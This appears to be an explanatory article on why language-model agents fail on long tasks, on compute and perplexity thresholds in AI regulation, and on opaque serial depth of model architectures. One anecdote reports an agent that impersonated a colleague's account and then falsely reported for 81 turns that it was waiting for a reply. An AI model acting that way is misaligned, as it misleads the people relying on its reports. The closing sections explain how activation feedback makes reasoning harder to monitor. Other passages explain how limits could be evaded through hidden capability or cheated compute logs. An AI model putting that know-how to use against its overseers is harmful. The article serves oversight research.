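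Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard, the risk of failure at each moment, changes during a task. If the hazard is constant, completing a 30-minute task twice should be as hard as completing a similar 60-minute task once. If it rises, the second half of the 60-minute task is riskier than the first, so two short runs are easier. When Zhao made this comparison on METR's data, no model showed clear signs of a falling hazard. For the five leading models in the older of two data releases, the results suggested a rising hazard. In the newer release, that result disappeared for tasks whose human completion times had been measured.

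The comparison relies on several assumptions that can't be checked with the data. One is that long tasks are no harder per minute than short ones. Answering the question would take experiments that stop the same task at several different points.

### Reading one's own mistakes

The error rate rises partly because a model imitates the mistakes in its own earlier output. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure must be a failure of execution. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns numbers to five-letter words. Each turn names a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "river" is −5, the total is 12 after "apple" and 7 after "river".

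Almost all the models got the first turn right. But without written reasoning, even the best of the first group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models lasted longer, even though the smaller ones could do a single step. Under the compounding formula, raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than a percentage point on a short test, but it increases the number of steps a model has a 50% chance of completing without a mistake from about 69 to 693.

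Accuracy also fell from turn to turn. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect, so length alone barely affected them. Their accuracy dropped as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and making the models larger didn't fix it. A plausible cause is that models are trained to continue text, and a history full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes.

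Asking models to recheck their totals gave mixed results, because the rechecking used up the context window and introduced new mistakes. Keeping only the most recent turns helped, because it removed old mistakes from the context. In Mittal's tasks, however, shortening the history made success decline faster. Cutting the history removes useful work along with the errors, so whether it helps seems to depend on the task.

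### Reasoning models and the models of 2026

Self-conditioning disappeared when Sinha and colleagues turned on reasoning in the Qwen3 models. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The models didn't refer back to those answers in their reasoning, and their chains of thought from earlier turns were no longer in the context window. Reinforcement learning may also have trained the models to produce a right answer instead of a likely continuation.

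Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. When the prompt listed many words at once, large models that answered directly could add at most about six numbers with 80% accuracy. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro added 120, Claude Sonnet 4 added 432 and GPT-5 added 2,176.

Models without long reasoning still had the problem in 2026. In Serval's experiment, adding 10 to the model's count at one point caused an error that the model never corrected in any of the 20 runs. Reminding the model of the true count before each record fixed the error within two steps. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that small programming models did better when they started over than when they read their own failed program, though the difference disappeared at 7 billion parameters. Reading solutions to other problems did no harm, so the extra text wasn't the cause. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open models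 answered science questions, and more than 75% of their wrong answers repeated a wrong answer already in the conversation.

The evidence for reasoning models is more mixed. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that reasoning models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary models on tasks that reward step-by-step work, but less often on one logic test. They can also identify a loop without escaping it. In *KellyBench* (2026), a test of betting strategies, one agent sent the same meaningless command about 50 times in a row, even while mentioning the problem in its reasoning.

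The strongest models still get worse as tasks gain steps. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) has models write programs that simulate chains of physical events. With 13 stages, the scores of GPT-6 Astra and of Claude Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code fell to roughly a fifth of their level on short chains. Astra's score fell much less when it ran in Codex, so the harness also affects the size of the drop. But longer chains are also harder problems, and none of these tests compares how a leading 2026 model performs with an error-free history and with a faulty one. They therefore don't show how much of the decline comes from models reading their own mistakes.

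The histories that Sinha and colleagues invented had no effects outside the text, but some agents change files or send messages. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) distinguishes an agent's record of its actions from the results of those actions. If an agent has deleted the wrong file, erasing the mistake from its history removes a bad example, but it also removes the only warning that the file is gone.

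### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports a run far longer than compounding errors would seem to allow. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. At an error rate of 0.1% per move, the chance of getting every move right is less than 1 in 10^455.

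Their system made a separate model call for every move. Each call received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the new position. No call included the long history of moves, so the model had no old mistakes to imitate.

Several calls voted on each move. The system kept sampling until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a single call is right with probability p, and all wrong calls agree on the same wrong answer (the worst case), the vote picks the right answer with probability:

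1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Small increases in k have an enormous effect over the whole puzzle:

| Error rate of one call | Lead required (k) | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 35% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 3 | 34% |
| 1% | 4 | 98.9% |

The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without long reasoning, and required a lead of three votes. The system made no mistakes. The compounding formula still applied, but voting had cut the error rate per move to about one in a billion.

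The formula assumes that calls fail independently, which was nearly true. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, often because the model's reasoning had become confused. The system discarded overlong and badly formatted answers instead of trying to repair them, which reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, though one move still needed 18 votes.

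With at least three calls per move, the run took more than three million calls. The required lead in votes grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total computation for s steps grows in proportion to s × ln(s). Asking for more moves per call would take much more computation, because votes count together only if the whole sequence matches. At an error rate of 0.1%, the expected computation is about 2.7 times higher with 1,000 moves per call and about 22,000 times higher with 10,000.

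The method suits this puzzle unusually well because the prompt supplied the strategy, every step had one right answer, and a short list of disks described everything the next call needed. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a simple program could also solve the puzzle. They chose it to test whether models can carry out a known plan, and leave finding the plan to future work. In an early experiment, a version that divided up problems on its own solved all its five-digit multiplications and about 95% of its six-digit ones.

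Someone designing a large program or a research project has no list of correct next steps. As with written proofs, good answers can differ too much for voting to work. Some bad choices also look fine until much later. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested models on decisions taken from long projects and found that they were less accurate when the consequences lay further ahead. Going from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting changed the scores of two GPT-5.6 models by −0.2 and +2.2 percentage points. More reasoning didn't help much because the evidence that would settle the choice didn't exist yet.

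### Where long runs go wrong

Most failures seem to begin early. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude read 95 failed runs by teams of agents and trace each failure to its source. The typical fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the visible failure came much later. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistaken belief behind the failure before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Since the study covers only failed runs, it can't show how often agents catch such mistakes in time.

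In one reported case, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

Returning an agent to an earlier point in its run would often not correct the error. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs, while in 56 the problem was a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. Rahman and colleagues similarly found that the first mistake was most often in reasoning or planning, and that it caused most of the rejected commands and repeated actions that fill a failing run. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) reports that agents choosing one step at a time rarely recovered from early short-sighted choices, but consistently recovered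 when they compared where different choices would lead.

Errors that carry over from one step to the next also cause most failures in data analysis. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), the share of failures that came from losing track of earlier work or building on wrong results ranged from 52% for GPT-5.4 to 69% for the open model Kimi K2.6. In the largest group, the step itself was correct but started from a wrong intermediate result.

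In about 43% of Rahman and colleagues' failed runs, no single mistake was decisive, and the run went wrong gradually. The last step looked correct in 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs, so the end of a run often doesn't show what went wrong. When six leading models read such runs to find the first mistake, the best model found it in fewer than a third.

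## What a limit on computation per step does and does not limit

Some researchers argue that language models must fail at hard tasks even if they never make a careless mistake. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. One forward pass does a bounded amount of computation.
2. Some tasks need more computation than that.
3. So a system built on a language model can't do those tasks.

Both premises are true, but the conclusion follows only for a system that gets a single pass. A model that writes 1,000 tokens gets about 1,000 passes, and each can build on the tokens already written. Applied to such a model, the argument would also imply that a pocket calculator can't add a column of figures, because it does only one operation per keypress.

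### Hallucination Stations

Sikka and Sikka (2025) make the argument in *Hallucination Stations*. Their theorem is that a language model, or an agent built on one, "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response" if a prompt of N tokens contains a task of complexity "O(n³) or higher", where n is less than N. By this complexity they mean that the work grows at least as fast as the cube of n. They also count a correct answer as a hallucination if the model reached it by accident. Landymore reported the result to a wider public in *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, a headline that omits the condition about complexity.

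Sikka and Sikka start their proof with attention, which takes about N²·d operations to process N tokens, each represented by a list of d numbers, whatever the tokens mean. They then cite the time hierarchy theorem of 1965, which shows that computers can solve some problems only when given more time. They conclude that the model can't do any task that needs more than N²·d operations. Their examples include listing every string of k tokens and checking that a route through 20 cities is the shortest.

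N²·d measures the computation in one step, but an answer takes many steps. Sikka and Sikka describe the model as doing a separate calculation for each new token, but they compare the whole task with only one of these calculations. Their first example has two possible tokens and strings of length ten. There are 1,024 such strings, so the full list is 10,240 tokens long. The model does one pass for each token, so its total computation grows with the length of the list.

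The theorem also fails for many prompts even if its stated limit is correct. The 3-billion-parameter model measured in the paper uses lists of 3,072 numbers, so d is 3,072. With a 1,000-token prompt, N²·d is about 3 billion. Since n is less than 1,000, n³ is less than 1 billion, and a task of n³ steps would fit within the limit.

The time hierarchy theorem also does not show that any particular task is hard. For the 20 cities, Sikka and Sikka count about 10^17 possible routes and assume that a checker must compare them all. A method from the 1960s finds the shortest route exactly in about 400 million steps, by storing the best way to visit each group of cities and building up from small groups to large ones. A model can write that program in a few hundred tokens and have an ordinary computer run it in seconds.

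### Their reply about reasoning models

Sikka and Sikka say they "intuitively" don't expect models that write long chains of thought to escape the limit, but they leave a rigorous analysis to later work. They argue that each step of the reasoning still has the same bounded computation, which may be less than the step needs, and that real token budgets are far too small for many complex tasks.

A step can be too large for one pass, but the model can often divide it further. The proofs about written steps show that a transformer can carry out any computation one tiny step at a time, given enough tokens. A budget also limits how many tokens the model may write, but a developer can raise that limit by allowing a longer run.

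They cite an Apple study of puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi as evidence. The Apple researchers report, in a passage of the abstract quoted by Willison, that accuracy collapsed beyond a certain difficulty. They also found that the models began to reason less on the hardest puzzles, even with enough tokens left. A larger token budget alone wouldn't fix that failure. But Goedecke, in *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, doubts that models always collapse at the same difficulty, or that the Towers of Hanoi is a good test of reasoning. The voting system that solved the 20-disk version without a mistake used only a small model, though its designers had supplied the strategy.

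Sikka and Sikka also concede that several language models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". This undermines most of the case against loops. If one model can exceed the limit by passing text to another, it can also do so by passing text to a later run of itself, which starts from that text just as another model would.

### What the argument gets right

Every step must still fit in one pass. The very small models that wrote out partial products without running totals failed because the final sum took more computation than one pass allows, and their earlier passes couldn't help with it.

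The model must also choose the right next step. Qwen3-32B lost track of the rotating object even though each turn needed only one lookup, so it isn't clear that more computation would have helped. This limit comes from what the model has learned and can't be derived from the number of operations in a pass.

Some tasks need too many steps for any loop to finish in a reasonable time. The Towers of Hanoi with 64 disks needs about 1.8 × 10^19 moves. At 100 moves a second, printing them all would take a language model or a conventional program almost six billion years.

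### What does bound the system

If a model runs T passes and each pass uses at most c operations, the model does at most T × c operations in total. A task that needs W operations therefore takes at least W/c passes.

For a model with P parameters, c is about 2P for each token, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Sikka and Sikka's own measurement fits this rule. Their model did 109,243,372,873 operations for any prompt of 17 tokens, and 2 × 3.2 billion × 17 is about 109 billion. (For such a short prompt, N²·d comes to less than a million operations per layer.)

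A model with 27 billion parameters therefore does about 54 billion operations per token:

| Tokens written | Operations | Time at 100 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 × 10^10 | 0.01 seconds |
| 1 million | 5.4 × 10^16 | 2 hours 47 minutes |

A model can't complete a task that needs 10^15 operations in one pass of 54 billion, but 18,519 passes provide enough operations. In practice it would probably need far more passes, because each one uses 54 billion operations even when it only writes a single digit.

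The rule leaves out the computation used to attend to earlier text. If the model has 60 layers and lists of 5,000 numbers, and every layer attends to all the text so far, each new token requires about 1.2 million extra operations for every token before it. After 45,000 tokens, the extra operations per token equal the rule's 54 billion. Over a chain of a million tokens, attention adds about 6 × 10^17 operations, or eleven times the figure in the table. If the surrounding program limits the window to 8,000 tokens, attention adds less than a fifth of the table's figure.

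The second constraint is how much the system can keep. At 17 bits per token, a million-token window holds at most 17 million bits, or about 2 megabytes. The activations that a model stores for reuse don't raise this total, since it could recompute them from the tokens. A calculation with more intermediate results than the window can hold needs outside storage. A one-terabyte disk can hold about 250 billion tokens of ordinary text, enough to fill the window 250,000 times. The model can read only one window of text at a time, so the hard part is finding the right piece.

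Tools also loosen the limit on work. The route-finding program is a few hundred tokens long, but it runs for 400 million steps of computation, none of which the model has to perform in a forward pass. T × c only has to cover writing the program and reading its result.

Elapsed time is harder to reduce, because passes that depend on one another must happen in order. Ten thousand agents can do ten thousand times the work of one, but they can't shorten a chain of a million dependent tokens. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem wrote about 13 million tokens each in at most 88 hours, an average of at least 41 tokens a second. At that speed, no single chain of written reasoning could have been much longer than 13 million tokens, however many agents took part.

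### What the law counts

The main legal thresholds count the total operations used in training. They do not measure how much a model computes per token or how many tokens its users let it write. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and gives its developer extra duties, if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for "frontier models" at 10^26, and includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total.

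Training the 27-billion-parameter model takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, because it includes computing how to adjust each parameter. With 15 trillion tokens of training text, the total is 2.4 × 10^24 operations, below both thresholds. The trained model could then reason for a million tokens about 185 million times before the computation used to run it reached 10^25 operations.

The 130 billion tokens that the Navier–Stokes agents wrote would have taken about 7 × 10^21 operations with a model of this size. A much larger model might use 2 trillion operations per token, which would bring the total to 2.6 × 10^23, still under 3% of the European threshold. (These figures exclude reading and long-range attention.) A law that applied the training threshold to each use would therefore not cover even one of the largest known efforts on a single problem.

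Ord (2025) argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that shifting computing power from training to inference (running the trained model) could undermine governance based on training thresholds. Gradient Flow's *AI Governance at the Crossroads* describes the concern that a model trained below a threshold could later gain advanced abilities through heavy computation during inference, without regulators noticing.

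Ord expected other effects, some of them reassuring. If the best results need a great deal of inference, a copy of a model's parameters is less useful to anyone without the computers to run it. In the revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), Ord expected this to reduce the importance of openly released models only "somewhat". The first models to match people might also have less impact, because each copy would be expensive to run. These effects apply when the extra inference happens after release. Ord considered the effects more ambiguous when a laboratory instead uses inference during training, for example by having a model generate solutions and learn from the good ones.

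The European threshold is only a presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below it on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. A training threshold can still identify the models that deserve a closer look, as long as the models that gain most from extra inference are those that took a lot of computation to train. How well this works depends on how much training a developer can replace with inference.

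### How far inference can replace training

In 2021, Andy Jones measured how far extra training can replace computation during play in programs that play the board game Hex. At the same level of play, ten times more training reduced the computation needed during play by a factor of about fifteen. Hex is a favourable case, because the program can search ahead through exact positions and always determine who has won.

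Charlie Snell and colleagues reported in 2024 that a smaller language model given extra computation at inference could beat one with 14 times as many parameters on mathematics problems that the smaller model could already sometimes solve. On the hardest problems, spending the same computation on more training worked better. If both models train on the same amount of text, the larger one takes 14 times as much computation to train. A model trained with about 7 × 10^23 operations could then match one at the European threshold on problems it can already sometimes solve.

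That is a large gap for a regulator, but it comes from one kind of task and from models that are now old. Each further gain also takes steadily more computation. For example, voting over 64 attempts raised o1's score on the AIME by only nine points.

More recent evidence combines the effects of inference and additional training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 have roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well they predicted text before any later training. But *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o scores 127 on a general scale of capability and o3 scores 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. California's threshold would count the computation used for that training, but not the computation o3 uses to write long chains of thought for its users.

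### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by a different measure, perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Its logarithm is the average of −ln q over the text, where q is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Lower is better, and a model that was always certain and right would have a log perplexity of zero.

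OpenAI measured 13 of its models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, they correspond to these typical probabilities (geometric averages) for the correct token:

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
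| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Pachocki proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. Developers may have little time to agree on these limits. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by 0.156 a year. At the faster rate, it would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months.

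Perplexity has one clear advantage over operation counts because it falls when a developer finds a way to train a better model with the same computers, while the operation count stays the same. But it still measures only single steps. OpenAI acknowledges in its post, according to overfeed.news's summary, that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity. A limit on perplexity would therefore restrict how well a model predicts each token, but not how much it can achieve by writing many of them.

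GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 were released almost three years apart but differ little in perplexity, according to OpenAI data that Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Most of the progress between them came from later training and the move to reasoning models. Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published the company's own curve and noted that the measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warned that a limit on pretraining would give laboratories a reason to push harder on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

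Comparing models from different companies is also awkward. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objects that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one divides it into 120 tokens and the other into 160, their log-perplexities are 1.0 and 0.75. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this isn't hard. Measuring loss per character would remove the difference in this example.

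Even with a common unit, a model with lower perplexity can get fewer answers right. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that this can happen when the less accurate model is more confident. Suppose each of ten questions has two possible answers. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 60% every time gets all ten right, with a log-perplexity of 0.51. Another model gives the right answer 99% on nine questions and 40% on the tenth. It gets the tenth wrong but has a lower log-perplexity, 0.10.

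A developer could also make a capable model look worse than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that can never write the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero. An auditor would easily spot that trick, but perhaps not a subtler one hidden in the training data.

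Larsen and colleagues worry more about what happens while a limit is in force. Laboratories could keep finding better training methods without using them, then catch up quickly if the limit lapsed. Existing models may already be good enough for further training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still think the proposal would help, because even a temporary delay would provide more time and developers could add other limits later. That seems right for a first standard, provided nobody treats a perplexity score as an upper bound on what a finished system can do.

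*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes another approach, in which companies log every job on their chips, including inference, and limit the share of computation that goes to making models more capable. In the paper's illustration, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method of checking the logs wouldn't withstand determined cheating, but they estimate that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%. Such a rule covers the experiments and reinforcement learning that perplexity doesn't capture. It would slow the development of new models without restricting how long a customer's copy of an existing one can run.

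The rule also depends on deciding which work makes models more capable. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather restrict some harmless work than exempt work that speeds up AI progress.

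## How much serial reasoning can go unwritten

Limits on training or perplexity do not determine how much reasoning a model can do between one written token and the next. An ordinary transformer can do only a limited amount, because results from the top layer can return to the first layer only as text. Researchers at Google DeepMind have given developers a way to calculate this limit. Several new designs would raise it enormously by feeding activations back into the model, and OpenAI may have used a mild form of one of them in GPT-6 Astra.

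### The longest path without text

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) treats a model as a circuit like the Boolean circuits of complexity theory, except that its wires can carry other numbers, not just 0 or 1. A gate can combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a simple function to one. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

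Adding four numbers takes two levels of gates, one to add them in pairs and one to add the two results. In general, adding n numbers takes log₂ n levels, rounded up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit multiplies its inputs by learned weights and adds up the products, and the hidden units then replace any negative result with zero:

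| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | Remove negatives | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The total is 9. The four units in a layer work at the same time, so widening a layer adds depth only by making the sums longer.

When a language model writes several tokens, the full circuit contains one copy of the network for each token, and the outputs of earlier copies feed into later ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mark certain points in this circuit as readable, normally the input and output tokens. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path from one readable point to the next.

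The definition uses the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, so it doesn't depend on what an engineer calls a layer. The circuit also has to be a reasonable size, because otherwise a giant table of every possible input and its answer would make almost any model look shallow.

For Google's open Gemma 3 models, the bounds depend slightly on T, the number of tokens in the text:

| Model | Bound for T tokens | Bound at the longest text it accepts |
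|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

These counts are of single operations, such as one addition, so 11,662 of them amount to far less reasoning than the same number of steps in an argument. The smallest model has 26 layers, so its count comes to about 170 operations per layer.

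Suppose the 27B model reads a 1,000-token question and writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning. The bound on its opaque depth rises from about 11,521 to 11,591, because the last pass attends to a longer text. But each pass can build on the token before it, so the bound on total depth rises to about 10,000 times that of a single pass, or 116 million, and almost all of the extra depth goes through text.

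All of these figures are upper bounds. Any circuit that computes the right function gives one, but finding the shallowest such circuit is generally too hard. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out the Gemma figures by hand, and they also wrote a program that calculates bounds in seconds. For the smallest model, the program gives 5,728 instead of 4,490 because it misses some ways to shorten the circuit. A better circuit might bring the figure well below 4,490, and a model may also use much less depth than its design allows. So although a low bound is evidence against long unwritten reasoning, a high bound isn't evidence that it happens.

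### What counts as readable

The result depends heavily on which points someone marks as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the information at a point, and whether training pushed the model to produce something like human writing there. They add that even a readable point shows the calculation only at one moment, and may not explain the method behind it.

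*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes the second test more specific. A point counts as readable if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images, and if its outputs are still limited to tokens that got their meaning from that training. The developer also must not have changed the model to treat the tokens as some other kind of data. This last condition excludes, for example, a model that translates its activations into long strings of words and back, since the words would be a code for the activations.

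For a standard transformer with L layers, lists of d numbers and a text of S tokens, their depth is roughly:

L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Both logarithms are rounded up. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, lists of 1,152 numbers and a maximum of 32,768 tokens, so the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17), or 1,976. Sheffield and colleagues' detailed count gives 1,954. Both totals are less than half of 4,490, mainly because a gate in these counts can compute any function of two 32-bit values, such as multiplying two numbers by their weights and adding the results. The 4,490 figure is for the same model, so depths are only comparable when they come from the same method.

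Text summaries and memory files don't increase opaque depth, because any unwritten chain of computation ends when it reaches the text, and a new one starts from there. An agent can work for days, go through many compactions and read its old notes, and its opaque depth is still that of one pass over the longest text it accepts. The same is true of a system of many agents that communicate only in text.

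Whether a token counts as "readable" here depends on where its meaning came from, not on whether anyone can understand it. If reinforcement learning gradually turns a chain of thought into gibberish, the depth stays the same. Sheffield and colleagues accept this so that a developer can calculate the depth before training, when nobody knows how legible the text will remain. Because the depth is calculated this way, it also stays the same when a model learns to do its written steps internally, as GPT-2 did with multiplication, even though the model then does more of the work unwritten.

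They also admit that the measure counts a trivial operation the same as a substantial one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, runs a repetitive rescaling procedure twice in each of its 61 layers. The procedure takes in only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, but it adds a depth of 100 each time, or 12,200 in all. They also worry that the measure might not register a change in which models that already reason at length in their activations begin sending each other activations instead of text. A large group of models could then work together without a readable record. They suggest also tracking the largest amount of computation that any group of models can do without going through text.

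Depth has grown slowly under the standard design. Sheffield and colleagues calculate that no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and they estimate that depth would double every three to four years if current trends continued.

### Feeding activations back

A developer can get much more depth by letting activations return to an earlier layer:

| Design | What returns to an earlier layer | Opaque depth |
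|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Written tokens only | One pass |
| Looped transformer | Activations, several times for each token | One pass times the number of loops |
| Coconut | Top-layer activations in place of a token | One pass times the number of hidden steps |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | Top-layer activations alongside each token | One pass times the number of tokens |
| Opaque memory | Activations from earlier sessions | Grows with the chain of memories |

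Some models carry a hidden state from token to token but don't belong in this table, because their updates are so simple that a shallow circuit can compute many of them in parallel. Sheffield and colleagues therefore count these models as only moderately deeper than ordinary ones. Moonshot's Kimi-K3, which uses such updates, is one of the deepest open models by their measure, and they consider it somewhat concerning.

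Coconut, a method that researchers at Meta introduced in 2024, lets a model reason without writing text. At each hidden step, the model feeds its top-layer activations into the first layer as the next input instead of choosing a token. After 1,000 such steps, it has done 1,000 times as much unwritten serial computation as in a single pass.

A list of activations can hold more than a token can, such as several possible routes through a network at once, but reasoning in activations makes training harder. An ordinary transformer can train on every position in a text simultaneously because the correct tokens are already there. Each hidden step depends on the one before it, so the model has to compute them in order. Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, found looped transformers easier to train than Coconut and used them for their experiments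 on hidden reasoning.

### Looped transformers

A looped transformer runs a token's activations through the same layers more than once before it writes the next token. Raschka describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026 that runs activations through its 22 layers twice, which doubles its opaque depth. It does about as much computation as a model with 44 layers and stores as many keys and values, but needs half the layer weights. A third pass improved the model a little more, but made training slower and less stable.

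The gains from looping look modest when looped and ordinary models are compared fairly. In the SMELT study that Raschka summarises, researchers matched the two for computation per token, number of parameters, and stored keys and values, and estimated that looped models needed 6.8% to 18% less training computation to predict text equally well. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...*, mentions studies with savings of 50% to 90%, but SMELT's matched comparison seems the better guide to what looping itself adds. Another study in Raschka's survey found that looping barely changed how many facts a model could store, but improved its multi-step mathematics.

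Some looped models let whoever runs them raise the opaque depth after training by changing the number of loops. One with 3.5 billion parameters has two opening layers, four shared layers that it loops through, and two closing layers. The number of loops varied randomly during training, so the model can be run with 8, 32 or 64. At 64 loops, each token goes through 260 layers' worth of computation. The model's score on a common-sense test levelled off after about eight loops, while school mathematics and programming benefited from more.

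Looping still doesn't let a model track a changing situation indefinitely. As Mozer and colleagues point out, it only makes the stack taller, so a state that changes with every token still reaches the top eventually. Each loop normally reads only what the same loop stored at earlier tokens. Sheffield and colleagues warn that the limit would disappear in a version whose loops share their stored keys and values. The first loop at a new token could then read what the last loop produced at an earlier one, and the opaque depth would grow with the length of the text. (Nanbeige's developers tried a form of sharing to save memory, but the model did worse.)

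### The full-bandwidth transformer

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, keep the written tokens and add a hidden channel next to them. After each token, the model combines its vector, e, with the top-layer activations that produced it, h. The next pass starts from:

(W₁h) ⊙ σ(W₂e)

W₁ and W₂ are learned tables of numbers, σ turns each number into one between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The token determines what fraction of each entry computed from the activations reaches the first layer. If an entry of W₁h is 4 and the token's value for it is 0.25, the first layer receives 1.

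Wang and colleagues say that the hidden channel doesn't make the total computation deeper. Their model has 24 layers, so 1,000 tokens involve up to 24,000 layers in sequence with or without the channel. But the channel increases the opaque depth, the longest stretch of computation that doesn't go through a token, from 24 layers to as many as 24,000. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes chains of thought harder to monitor.

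To avoid training one token at a time, the method runs the model over the whole text more than once. In the second run, each position receives the activations that the first run computed for the position before it. A third run does the same with the results of the second. In the schedule that used less computation, 75% of training used one run, 22% used two and 3% used three. This took 1.28 times the usual computation. Without the three-run portion, the model became unstable when the feedback went on for longer than it had in training.

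A second schedule used 1.5 times the usual computation. These are its results for models with a billion parameters, after further training to follow instructions:

| Test | Ordinary, 400 billion tokens | Full-bandwidth, 400 billion tokens | Ordinary, 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 68.4% | 70.7% | 70.1% |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 46.4% | 49.0% | 47.4% |
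| HumanEval, programming | 44.9% | 46.4% | 50.0% |
| MBPP, programming | 40.3% | 41.4% | 41.9% |

The models in the first two columns used different amounts of computation in training. The full-bandwidth model used as much as ordinary training on 600 billion tokens. But it did slightly better in mathematics than a model trained on a trillion tokens, and the feedback adds less than 1% to the computation needed to write each token. Nobody has published a test at the scale of a leading model.

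Before instruction training, the model often wrote shorter solutions when it used the feedback. This effect weakened afterwards, perhaps because the model had learned to imitate solutions written out in the ordinary way.

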